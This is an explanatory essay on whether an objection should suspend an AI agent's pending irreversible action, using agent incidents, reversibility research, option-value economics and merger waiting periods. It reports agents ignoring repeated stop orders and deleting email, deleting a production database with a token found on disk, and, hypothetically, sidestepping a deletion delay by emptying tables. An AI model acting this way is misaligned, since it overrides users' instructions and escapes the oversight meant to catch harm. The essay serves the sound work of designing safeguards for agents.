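# Should an objection automatically suspend an AI agent's pending irreversible action?

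## What it means to freeze an agent's pending action

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, and those tasks now include deleting data, sending money and signing documents. Some of these actions cannot be undone. A freeze keeps such an action pending until somebody decides whether it should go ahead. Courts, competition authorities and parliaments have long had ways to delay a decision before it takes effect, but they differ a good deal in what triggers the delay. It is an open question whether an objection alone should be enough to freeze an AI agent's action.

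In a widely reported accident in February 2026, objections failed to stop an AI agent from deleting email. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend), was running an agent called OpenClaw on a Mac mini at home. She asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox (Goldman, 2026, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*), but on her real inbox the agent started deleting emails.

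In the chat screenshots that Willison (2026) described, Yue asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop and do nothing at 6:02, and typed "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands throughout, one of them annotated "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue could not halt it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported that the agent had deleted hundreds of emails by then. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) recounted that Yue's post drew close to 10 million views and that speakers debated the episode on the main stage of Mobile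 World Congress.

Two things went wrong here, and one was that the agent lost an instruction. When a conversation outgrows what the model can hold, the software replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. Yue's explanation was that the summary left out her instruction to wait. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with another model and a mock inbox. The agent made unapproved deletions in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of 100 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the user's constraint.

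Forgetting does not explain why the agent carried on after Yue's later messages, which were the newest thing in the chat. They were objections, and they had no hold on the next command. When Wang and colleagues had the user repeat the constraint straight after compaction, sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13. So saying it again helped, but it did not bar anything. (Commenters told Yue that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop". If they were right, an objection counted only in one exact wording.)

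### From tool call to commit point

The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed to reach particular goals. The agents discussed here use a language model to decide what to do. The model produces only text, so it acts by writing a tool call, a structured request such as "delete message 4172", which ordinary software outside the model carries out.

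A pending action is one that the agent has decided on or submitted but that has not yet changed anything in the world. It may stay pending for milliseconds or days, until it reaches the commit point, after which neither the agent nor its operator can call it back on their own. An objection is a statement by someone other than the acting agent that a particular pending action should not go ahead, and it can freeze the action only if it arrives before the commit point. In Yue's inbox, each command was pending only very briefly, but the commands kept coming for minutes. Each of her messages came too late for the emails already gone but early enough for the rest.

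Railway, a company that hosts software in the cloud, has widened the gap on purpose. Its customers keep databases on storage volumes, which work like disks, and deleting a volume destroys whatever is on it. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, traces a deletion through the company's software:

1. A user stages the deletion in the dashboard. This is a proposal and has no effect yet.
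2. The user confirms it. The server checks that the user has access and, because the change is destructive, that the user is an administrator and passes a second login check if the account has one.
3. The software stamps the volume with a deletion time 48 hours ahead and emails the administrators.
4. The software waits. If a cancel signal arrives, it clears the stamp and restores the volume.
5. If 48 hours pass without a signal, a second process detaches the volume from the services that use it and tells the machine holding the data to destroy it.

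An objection could in principle come at any point before step 5. During staging, a colleague who knows about the change can argue against it, but the software has not yet notified anyone. The check at step 2 covers only whether the user is allowed to delete the volume, so a colleague cannot use it to question whether the user should. The practical time to object is the 48-hour wait, because the administrators know about the deletion, the data still exist and one signal will save them. The commit point comes when the wait ends.

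Even this is not quite a freeze, because in the simplified code Abdelwahab prints, the waiting process ends in either restoration or destruction. An administrator who suspects a mistake but needs three days to check cannot pause the countdown. The administrator can only prevent the destruction by cancelling outright, which leaves the other person to start again.

The software's developer also decides where the commit point is. In April 2026, Railway customer antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgres volume lost* using the company's programming interface to delete the wrong volume, which held the production data. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window before a deletion became permanent covered only deletions made in the dashboard, and that deletions through the programming interface were immediate and permanent. An AI agent deleted a customer's database through the same interface,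 using an access token it had found on disk. In his account of that incident on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab writes that the company has since extended the 48-hour window to all deletions, so the same command now reaches its commit point two days later.

A long delay between a request and its execution is little use if nobody can see the pending action. The user who started *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a thread on Railway's help forum, got a message that a volume was "deleted" when the system had only queued it for deletion. The dashboard didn't show volumes that were attached to no service, so it offered no way to see or cancel their pending deletion. That user wanted the data deleted, but someone who wanted to save it would have had the same trouble.

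Researchers have begun to build such gaps into agents' tools more generally. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. The paper's software makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them later, though sometimes for a fee. It holds the email back and gives the agent a receipt showing that the message is queued. It sends the email only once the whole booking is final. If the flight falls through, it cancels the reservations and discards the email. In a test of irreversible sends, the software released all 500 valid ones and none of the 500 invalid ones, though this depends on someone having labelled each kind of act correctly beforehand. The software releases an act once earlier, conflicting work has finished, and does not check whether anyone objects. But the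 design allows an extra check just before release, which could look for objections.

*Cordon* (2026), which proposes a similar system, describes a tradeoff in when to run such a check. An early check can block an effect before it does damage. A later one can use more evidence of the agent's actual behaviour, but an irreversible effect may already have occurred by then.

### Three defaults

Once there is a gap before the action executes, the designer has to decide what happens if nobody responds and what happens if somebody objects. There are three possible defaults.

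| Default | Nobody speaks | Someone objects |
|---|---|---|
| Act unless a decision-maker stops it | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead, unless the decision-maker is persuaded in time |
| Act unless someone objects | The action goes ahead | The action waits for a decision |
| Act only if someone consents | The action waits | The action waits if the objector's consent is the one required; otherwise the objection is only an argument put to whoever can consent |

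Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale of automation, which *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) reprints in adapted form, has ten levels. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts by itself. Level 6 is close to "act unless someone objects", except that a veto normally cancels the action, while a freeze only suspends it.

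*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) makes a similar distinction for today's agents. When the user is an "approver", the agent asks before taking consequential actions. When the user is an "observer", the agent plans and does everything, and the user gets activity logs and an emergency off switch. Yue had asked to be an approver but ended up as an observer, and the off switch was in another room.

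Asking for consent is probably the safest default for any single action. But it takes somebody's attention every time, including the many times when nothing is wrong, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "meaningless approvals" among its unsolved problems. Acting unless someone objects takes attention only when someone cares enough to speak. However, it treats silence as permission, which is reasonable only if the people who might object know about the action and have time to respond. Letting a decision-maker judge each objection interrupts the agent's work least, but it also protects least, since the action can take effect while the decision-maker is still reading the objection.

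### What a freeze leaves alone

A frozen action stays intact and can run exactly as submitted if the objection fails, so a mistaken objection causes a delay. Cancellation ends the action, so if the objector turns out to be wrong, somebody has to start over by proposing it again, and the opportunity may be lost.

A freeze also does not undo steps the agent has already taken. A rollback tries to do that, but often cannot. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that cancelling a tool call does not remove data that someone has already copied, and reverting a file on one computer does not retract a published release. In the holiday booking, a freeze on the email would leave the flight, hotel and car reserved.

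A person can also shut down the whole agent, as Yue did. That stops the agent's useful work too, and it may not stop the pending action. If an agent had submitted one of Railway's delayed deletions, shutting down the agent would not save the volume, because the countdown runs on Railway's servers. A freeze can be much narrower. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes a pause that blocks an agent's next tool call without ending its task, and has the agent ask a question, check a fact or hand over to someone else. An unmet condition, such as a missing authorisation, triggers the pause in that design, but an objection could trigger the same kind of pause.

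### Five older institutions

Law and government have several ways to delay or block a pending act. A standstill period is a fixed wait before an act can take effect, whether or not anyone objects. Many competition laws impose one on large mergers. An injunction is a court order that bars an act, and a judge can grant an interim one after weighing both sides but before a full trial. Under automatic suspension, the objection itself stops the act. In European Union procurement law, for instance, a losing bidder's timely challenge stops a public authority from signing the contract, even though no one has yet ruled on the merits. A suspensive veto delays a decision until others override the veto or it lapses. Louis XVI had such a veto over laws under the French constitution of 1791. A two-person rule blocks an act until two authorised people consent, and armed forces use it to guard nuclear weapons.

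Where an injunction is needed to stop an act, the act can proceed until a decision-maker grants one. Under automatic suspension or a suspensive veto, it can proceed unless someone objects. Only one office holds the veto, while any qualifying bidder can trigger automatic suspension by challenging a contract. The two-person rule requires two people to consent before the act proceeds. A standstill delays the act so that someone has time to stop it, but does not determine who may do so or on what grounds.

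### Two ways to be wrong

Each of these arrangements can fail by letting a harmful action through or by holding up a good one. If a judge becomes more willing to stop actions without gaining any new information, fewer harmful ones get through but more good ones are held up. Better information can reduce both errors, and a freeze mainly provides time to gather it.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured how often AI supervisors missed a failing run and how often they interrupted a good one. Other models worked through tasks in a simulated online shop. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor saw the run so far and could let the action pass or, once per run, replace it with another. Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success, but the supervisors did not know which. The five supervisors intervened in 59 to 62 of the failing runs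 and in 1 to 8 of the good ones.

Those are decent figures for detecting trouble, but intervening did not always prevent failure. The interventions raised the success rate of the failing runs by 30.6 to 45.5 percentage points, which means many of them still failed. False alarms did almost no damage, mainly because the supervisor immediately substituted another action and the agent carried on. A false alarm would do more damage if it froze the action overnight while waiting for a human.

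The number of good runs held up for every bad one also depends on how often runs go wrong. Most runs in the experiment were going wrong, which is hopefully not true of agents in ordinary use. If one run in a hundred went wrong, a supervisor that stops 1 good run in 25 would hold up about four good runs for every bad one, and a supervisor that stops 8 in 25 would hold up about 32. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm the delay does. Wrongly freezing a deletion of old files takes up a little storage, but a home buyer may lose the house if the payment is wrongly frozen.

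## Which actions can be undone

Suspending an action is most useful when nobody could undo it afterwards. If a deleted file is backed up, it can be restored later even if the objection is overruled. A designer who wants objections to suspend only the dangerous actions therefore needs to sort actions by what it would take to undo them.

*POLAR* (2026) recounts that in classical planning research, which predates language models, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state before it. Database engineers added a weaker notion in 1987 with the saga, a long job made of small steps, each paired with a later step that compensates for it if the job fails. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) applied both ideas to agents in *Revisable by Design*. In their scheme, creating a file is reversible, because deleting it restores the earlier state exactly. Booking a ticket is compensable,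 because the traveller can cancel for a fee. Settling a payment and deleting the only copy of some data are irreversible.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* adds another class, pausable, which describes an action before its commit point. The other classes describe an action after that point. The same action can be pausable at first and irreversible later. For example, deleting a storage volume on Railway is pausable for 48 hours and then becomes irreversible.

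### The consequence, not the command

Most undo buttons reverse a command. That is often enough, but, as with a published release, the consequences may already have reached other people. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring a state exactly:

1. Somebody recorded the earlier state in full.
2. Whoever acted already has the authority to write it back, without another person's help.
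3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The third condition rules out much of what agents do for people, since a message that nobody receives is not much use.

Even a private file can fail the test if somebody else has worked on it since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, sometimes had a colleague edit it afterwards, and then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy always brought back the original text, but it also erased the colleague's work in all eight cases where a colleague had edited the file. Another method, which removes only the agent's changes, kept the colleague's work when the two had edited different paragraphs. When they had edited the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

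In tests with unsaved drafts, reopening a closed browser tab restored plain text boxes in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Drafts in a rich text editor came back empty in all three. "Close tab" therefore has no single class, because whether it can be undone depends on what was in the tab and which browser was running.

### Six actions

The classes below assume an ordinary office setup.

| The agent... | Class | Cost of undoing | Deadline for undoing |
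|---|---|---|---|
| edits a private file | Reversible if an earlier version exists | Little, unless somebody has edited the file since | When the saved version expires |
| sends an email | Compensable if a correction repairs the harm, otherwise irreversible | A correction and perhaps an apology | Delivery, to stop it; a correction has to arrive before the reader acts |
| makes a payment | Compensable if the recipient will refund it, otherwise irreversible | Fees, and the time spent chasing the money | Settlement, to cancel it; then whatever the refund terms allow |
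| deletes a database | Reversible with a full backup or a delayed deletion, otherwise irreversible | The restoration, plus any data newer than the backup | The end of the retention period |
| publishes a post | Compensable if a correction reaches the readers, otherwise irreversible | Taking it down and publishing a correction | The first reader, for a clean withdrawal |
| discloses a secret | Irreversible | For a password, replacing it everywhere; for a diagnosis, no payment buys back the privacy | None, though replacing a password helps only until somebody uses it |

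Whether a sent email counts as reversible depends on who classifies it. Zhai and colleagues class it as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Each classification fits some emails. A second email can repair nearly all the harm from a wrong meeting time, but not the harm from attaching the salary list. Software that receives only the command "send email" cannot distinguish these cases, so it has to check the email's contents or treat every email as irreversible.

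The password and the diagnosis differ in a similar way. Disclosing either one is irreversible because nobody can make a reader forget it, but the owner of a leaked password can still prevent most of the later consequences by changing it.

### How often agents do something irreversible

The best available figure for how many agent actions are irreversible comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through the company's public interface. Only 0.8% of them, about 8,000 calls, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the figure is roughly right, a rule that lets objections suspend irreversible actions would leave more than 99% of an agent's calls unaffected.

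The method has some weaknesses. Anthropic's model Claude classified each call from its context, and the researchers could not check the underlying data by hand because of privacy rules. Claude also could not tell real work from tests. The sample covers one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering.

More importantly, the 0.8% figure is a share of calls, not tasks. A coding agent may edit files a hundred times before it publishes anything, and every edit counts in the denominator. If irreversible calls were scattered at random, about 55% of hundred-call tasks would contain at least one. They are surely more clustered than that, so the true share of tasks is probably lower, but it could still be far above 0.8%.

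The share may also have grown since. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked downloads of 177,436 agent tools and found that tools that change their environment, rather than only read it, rose from 27% of downloads in January 2025 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads don't measure use, and most changes are reversible, but agents have been getting more chances to do damage.

Unnecessary damage seems to be much rarer. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, audited 2,518 benchmark runs in programming, computer use and science. They flagged 65 unsafe actions, none of which the task required, and 75% of them were irreversible. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute. The benchmark scored the run as solved.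 The count is approximate because the AI judges in the audit disagreed most on this kind of question, and rates in deployment may differ from those in benchmarks.

### What waiting is worth

The economic argument for delaying an irreversible act dates from two 1974 papers. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are not averse to risk. In *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) reached a similar conclusion about developments that harm the environment.

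In economics, the OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying a decision to take an irreversible action. A delay has this value only if there is uncertainty, the action is irreversible and there is a chance to learn something while waiting.

Suppose an agent proposes to delete an old archive. Deleting it today saves $100 in storage, $10 this month and $90 later. There is a 20% chance that auditors will ask for the archive, in which case having it is worth $300. Otherwise it is worth nothing. The company will find out whether the auditors want it before next month begins.

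| Choice | Not needed (80%) | Needed (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Keep for good | $0 | $300 | $60 |
| Wait a month, then decide | $90 | $300 | $132 |

A manager who compares only the first two rows will delete the archive, which is the mistake Henry described. Waiting is better than either of those options because the company can still delete the archive later if nobody needs it.

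To find the quasi-option value, imagine that the company waits but learns nothing. It would then delete the archive next month, for a value of $90. Learning raises this to $132, so the information is worth $42. Waiting costs $10 in storage, which leaves a net gain of $32 over deleting now. (Finance has a related concept called option value. It corresponds to the $32 here, and people often confuse the two.)

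Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, turned the comparison into a rule that a business should commit to an investment only when deferring it costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, related this later work on investment to the environmental papers. The same considerations apply whether the irreversible step is building a factory or a road through a forest.

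Of the conditions that make waiting worthwhile, the chance to learn is the one an agent's case is most likely to lack. If nobody looks into the objection during the freeze, the company spends $10 and learns nothing. If the month's enquiries would reveal only one needed archive in ten, the information is worth $4.20, less than the $10 cost of waiting, and the company should delete now. An objection helps most when it raises a question that somebody can answer soon, such as whether the auditors have finished.

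### When waiting is the irreversible choice

The archive was an easy case because the company could delete it next month almost as well as today. The calculation changes if the storage contract lets the company cancel only today and otherwise commits it to paying the full $100. Waiting then yields nothing if the archive turns out to be useless and $300 if somebody needs it, an average of $60, while deleting now is still worth $100. The company has the same chance as before to learn whether the archive is needed, but it can no longer save the $100 if it learns that the archive is useless.

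Many tasks that people delegate to agents, such as filing an appeal or bidding for a contract, have deadlines. If an objection freezes a filing at 4 pm and the court stops accepting papers at 5 pm, then unless somebody lifts the freeze within the hour, it effectively cancels the filing, even if the objection was wrong.

Medicine has harder cases, because treating and waiting can both do permanent harm. A drug that dissolves blood clots can save brain tissue after a stroke, but doctors generally have to give it within about four and a half hours, and it can cause a fatal bleed. They wait for a brain scan first, because it takes minutes and shows whether the patient is already bleeding. They would not wait until the next day for a better scan, because the brain tissue would be dead by then. Whether a delay is justified depends on how much doctors can learn before the patient loses the benefit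 of treatment.

Economists found the same conflict in pollution control. A long-lived pollutant is hard to remove, which favours acting early, but money spent on control equipment is hard to recover, which favours waiting. No general rule determines which consideration is stronger. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the case for preserving flexibility holds more widely than economists had recognised, but finds that it fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later.

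So the designer has to consider both what becomes impossible if the agent acts and what becomes impossible if it waits, rather than label the action alone as "irreversible". *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on both acting and abstaining. Each of its 263 pairs has one task the agent should carry out and a nearly identical one it should not, and an agent passes a pair only if it gets both right. An agent that always refuses or always acts therefore scores zero.

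### Getting the class wrong

The best of the 17 models that Liu and colleagues tested passed 59.5% of the pairs, and 13 passed fewer than half. Some agents recognised the problem only after causing it. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, they cancelled the flight before finding that no suitable seat was available. They then reported that the rebooking had failed, and the user was left without a flight. An agent like this would also be a poor judge of which of its own actions an objection should be able to suspend.

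Earlier models were also weak at judging consequences, sometimes overestimating them and sometimes underestimating them. *From Interaction to Impact* (2024) had language models label the effects of actions in phone apps. Accuracy on the harder categories, which included reversibility, ranged from 22.59% to 67.13%, and the models often overestimated the impact of minor actions. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) used 4,939 actions on real websites that people had labelled as safe, low-risk or high-risk. OpenAI's o3 missed about half or more of the high-risk actions, depending on the websites. Models also treated a "Checkout" button as high-risk when clicking it did not necessarily place an order. Those models are long out of date, and a small model that Zheng and colleagues trained for the task already did much better, with about 80% accuracy. But any system that judges a button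 by its name could still easily make the "Checkout" error.

Tool makers could label their own tools instead. Many agent tools already carry hints from their makers, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi compared these hints with their own five-level labels for 481 tools and found differences for 118. The hints would have let 20 tools run without the approval that the researchers' labels required, and would have required approval for 41 tools that those labels let run without it.

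Their labels are also open to dispute. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI assistant, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 as harder to undo than labeled. Much of the disagreement was about whether to count outsiders who might see a change, and about who would carry out the recovery. Both questions depend on what "undo" means, so a more capable classifier would not settle them by itself.

Some actions also look harmless in isolation. An agent that has just read private data can leak it by fetching a web page, because it can put the data in the address it requests, and whoever runs the website then has it. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 29 recorded attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. A rule that required approval only for writes caught 18. A rule that also treated web requests as possible disclosures once the agent had read data caught all 29. It added only nine approval requests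 across 1,209 ordinary runs, though those runs already had 1,895.

To avoid fixed labels, *POLAR* searches before each call for a sequence of actions that would undo it. The search relies on a description of what each tool does, and the version its developers tested does not simulate the full state after the action. If the description omits a side effect, the search can find an "undo" that leaves it in place.

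If the software wrongly treats an action as reversible, an objection may not suspend it and the harm is permanent. If it wrongly treats an action as irreversible, people get unnecessary pauses. Waghmare and Sufi therefore label any unrecognised call irreversible, which seems right for a new tool. But Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, point out that people who get too many approval requests start clicking "approve" by reflex. They suggest sorting actions by potential damage as well as by reversibility. For example, posting "thanks!" in a team chat is strictly speaking irreversible, but nobody should have to review it.

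### Making the action reversible

Changing an action is often better than classifying it more accurately. Zhai and colleagues argue that once an agent has done something irreversible, better planning or a better underlying model cannot bring back the lost options. The only way to reduce such losses is to change the tools or the order of the steps. The stranded traveller's agent could have avoided the problem without a special tool by looking for a seat before cancelling the flight.

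Snapshots are the most general remedy. *Parallax* (2026) proposes that before any destructive action, software save enough of the current state to restore it later. In the archive example, suppose the company could pay $3 to keep a compressed copy for the month and $5 to restore it. Deleting now with this copy is worth $97 if nobody needs the archive and $302 if somebody does, or $138 on average. Waiting is worth $132, so if the backup is cheap enough, the company should let the agent go ahead and deal with any objection afterwards.

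But the copy has to exist before the action runs. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, an action counts as restorable by snapshot only once the software has confirmed the snapshot. Otherwise, it keeps its original class. Snapshots also made little difference to how often their system would have interrupted people. Of 59 recorded additions to files, 15 met the conditions, one in an ordinary run and 14 in runs where the benchmark's creators had planted an attack.

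Soft deletion, which Railway uses, hides data first and destroys it later. This works well when the deletion was a mistake, but it is unwelcome when somebody has a good reason to want the data gone at once. Delayed sending similarly leaves time to cancel a message. Gmail can hold an email for up to 30 seconds after the user presses "send", which is long enough to catch a wrong address but too short for a colleague to read the message and object. A longer hold would give the colleague time but make email slower.

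Rollback works only on systems the operator controls. *Parallax* acknowledges that its snapshots cannot undo sent emails, published messages or calls to other companies' services, and recommends human approval for such actions.

An agent can also make mistakes when it undoes something. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that had done their work correctly and were then falsely told they had made a mistake, and found that they often rolled back or deleted the correct work. Damage to correct work fell by about 72% when destructive calls were held back until the agent cited evidence in its workspace or the user confirmed a second time. An agent that receives an objection should therefore leave its finished work alone until somebody has checked whether the objection is right.

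## Waiting periods that leave time to object

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, and its attached backups. The deletion took one command and nine seconds, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was supposed to be doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system kept for testing.

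In the Railway incident, an AI agent deleted a database belonging to PocketOS, a Railway customer, using an access token it had found on disk. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* explains that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. It treated the deletion as a step toward fixing something else, and the token gave it access to everything in the customer's account. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage. Railway eventually recovered the data, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, so PocketOS had good reason to think they were gone.

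A right to object would not have helped here, because nobody can read a command, see what is wrong with it and stop it in nine seconds. A longer run gives a user slightly more chance to intervene. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If it deleted them at a steady rate, a user who stopped it after 20 seconds would still have lost about 9,000 files.

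A waiting period gives people more time to object. A week after the PocketOS deletion, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced a 48-hour window for undoing volume deletions made through its programming interface. Competition authorities have run a much larger waiting-period system for almost fifty years.

### Why merging companies have to wait

Once two companies merge, they combine their staff, close duplicate offices and learn each other's prices and customers. A court that later orders them to separate cannot make them forget what they learned or bring back the employees who left.

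The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ) share the job of reviewing mergers in the US. According to the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, companies used to complete questionable mergers before either agency had time to examine them. The agencies then had to sue afterwards, while consumers bore the harm, and even when they proved that a merger was illegal, the courts often would not undo it. Congress responded with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, which makes companies report large deals in advance and wait:

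1. The buyer and the seller each file a notification with both agencies. Smaller deals are exempt. The main threshold rose to $126.4 million in February 2025.
2. The companies wait 30 days, or 15 if the deal is a cash offer to shareholders or a bankruptcy sale. The agencies can end the wait early.
3. If the agency handling the case wants to know more, it issues a second request, which is a demand for further documents and data. The companies then have to wait until both have substantially complied, and usually for another 30 days after that.
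4. When this time runs out, the companies may complete the merger. An agency that wants to stop them has to go to court.

A second request works much like a freeze triggered by an objection. The agency does not have to prove anything to a judge first, and the companies cannot close the deal while the request is outstanding. But only the two agencies can issue one. A competitor or customer can complain to them, which may persuade them to investigate, but a complaint does not extend the wait by itself.

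The agency can delay a merger on suspicion alone, but only for a limited time, and it needs a judge to prevent one. In August 2025 the FTC challenged Edwards Lifesciences' plan to buy JenaValve, which was developing a competing heart valve device. A court later blocked the purchase, and the companies gave up the deal. The FTC lost its case against GTCR's purchase of Surmodics, a maker of coatings for medical devices, although the lawsuit led the companies to sell part of a competing business.

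In practice, the agencies often get more time than the law gives them. On December 2, 2026, the FTC sued to stop the uniform supplier Cintas from buying its competitor UniFirst, two months after both companies certified that they had complied with their second requests (Robinson, 2026, *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260*). Companies often sign a timing agreement, promising not to close the deal for some time after complying. In July 2026, the DOJ introduced a new model agreement, which Law360's *DOJ Looks To Streamline Some Merger Reviews* described as part of an effort to focus investigations on the main issues early.

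### The European version

Article 7 of the European Union's Regulation 139/2004 bars companies from carrying out a large merger until the European Commission has approved it or the deadline for a decision has passed.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| First wait | Usually 30 days | 25 working days, or 35 in some cases |
| What leads to a longer wait | A second request | The Commission has "serious doubts" and opens an in-depth review |
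| Length of the longer wait | Until both companies comply, then usually 30 days | 90 working days, or up to 125 with extensions |
| Who can block the merger | A court, at an agency's request | The Commission |
| If the authority is silent at the deadline | The companies may close, but an agency can still sue later | The law treats the merger as approved |

Silence lets the merger go ahead in both places, which puts pressure on the authority rather than the companies. The EU rules also protect the Commission from companies that try to run out the clock. The first period starts only when the notification is complete, and the clock can stop if the Commission has to issue a formal demand for information because of something a company did or failed to do. An agent's operator would need a similar rule if a deletion went ahead by default after 48 hours. Otherwise, the operator could win simply by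 answering questions slowly. (What should happen to a frozen agent action when nobody decides is a separate question, which comes up later.)

### What a wait costs when most deals are fine

In the US fiscal year that ended in September 2025, companies reported 1,944 deals for which the FTC and DOJ could have issued a second request. The agencies report that they opened an initial investigation into 189 of these deals (9.7%) and issued 41 second requests (2.1%). They took action against 18 deals, including two that the companies either did not have to report or did not report.

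The European Commission also reviews few deals closely. MLex's *EU Commission cleared 370 corporate deals in 2025* (2026) reports that 88% of deals went through a simplified procedure and that the Commission approved nine with conditions. It prohibited none, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Publishes 2025 Competition Policy Report*.

About 46 US deals therefore waited without a second request for every deal that got one. If they had all waited the full 30 days, that would come to almost 1,400 days of waiting per second request. The true figure is lower because the agencies released some deals early. Counting days also overstates the burden of waiting, since companies making purchases worth hundreds of millions of dollars usually have other work to do in that month, such as arranging financing.

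The number of second requests also understates the benefit of the wait, because some companies presumably never propose a merger when they know the agencies would see it in time to object. Nobody can count those deals, so the 2.1% alone is not enough to judge whether the wait is worthwhile.

The few deals that get a closer look face long delays. Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review* calculated that significant US merger investigations ending in 2025 took an average of 12.3 months from the deal's announcement, up from 11.3 the year before. Reviews seem to have become shorter since then. Akin, a law firm that tracks them, found that timelines continued to fall in 2026.

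The agencies have two main ways to keep the cost down. They exempt small deals, and they can release harmless ones early. How much they use early release is a matter of policy:

| Fiscal year | Requests for early release | Granted |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,374 | 1,102 |
| 2024 | 858 | 3 |
| 2025 | 911 | 265 |

The law barely changed between those years, but in 2024 almost every harmless deal had to wait the full period. If a designer adds a waiting period to an agent, obviously harmless actions will probably also wait the full period unless someone has the job of releasing them early.

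### Closing early without closing

Nothing physically prevents two companies from acting as one during the wait, so the authorities rely on fines. In the US, a company can owe up to $53,088 for each day it breaks the rules.

In July 2021, the oil producer Verdun agreed to buy a competitor, EP Energy, for $1.4 billion. According to the US Department of Justice's *Oil Companies to Pay Record Civil Penalty*, EP then let Verdun and XCL, a company under the same management, take control of important parts of its daily business before the required waiting period ended. Among other things, they stopped EP's planned drilling at a time when oil was scarce and gasoline prices were soaring. EP's ownership had not formally changed, but much of what the waiting period was supposed to prevent had already happened.

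The three companies agreed in January 2025 to pay $5.6 million, a record for this kind of violation. XCL and Verdun owed half and EP owed the other half (Gibson Dunn, 2025), so the seller was also penalized for letting the buyers take control early. But the total was only 0.4% of the price of the deal. The court did not enter its final judgment until February 2026, more than four years after the purchase agreement, when no penalty could undo the reduction in oil supply in 2021.

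European fines can be much larger. In 2018 the Commission fined the telecoms company Altice €124.5 million over its purchase of PT Portugal, and the EU courts later reduced the amount slightly. The purchase agreement had given Altice a veto over some of PT Portugal's ordinary business decisions, and Altice had intervened in running the company before the Commission had approved the deal.

An agent could do much the same thing without intending to evade the rules. If it cannot delete a database for 48 hours, it might empty the tables one by one because that also frees the space. Railway's waiting period did not yet cover the programming interface, so the PocketOS agent did not need a workaround. A waiting period therefore has to cover every route to the same consequence. Software has one advantage over merger law because it can often block the action rather than punish somebody for it years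 later.

### Freezing only part of an action

Competition law sometimes suspends only part of a deal. If a bidder buys a company's shares from many sellers on the stock exchange, a long wait could ruin the bid. Article 7 therefore lets the bidder buy the shares straight away, provided that it promptly notifies the Commission. The bidder must not use the votes attached to the shares, which would give it control, unless the Commission permits this to protect its investment.

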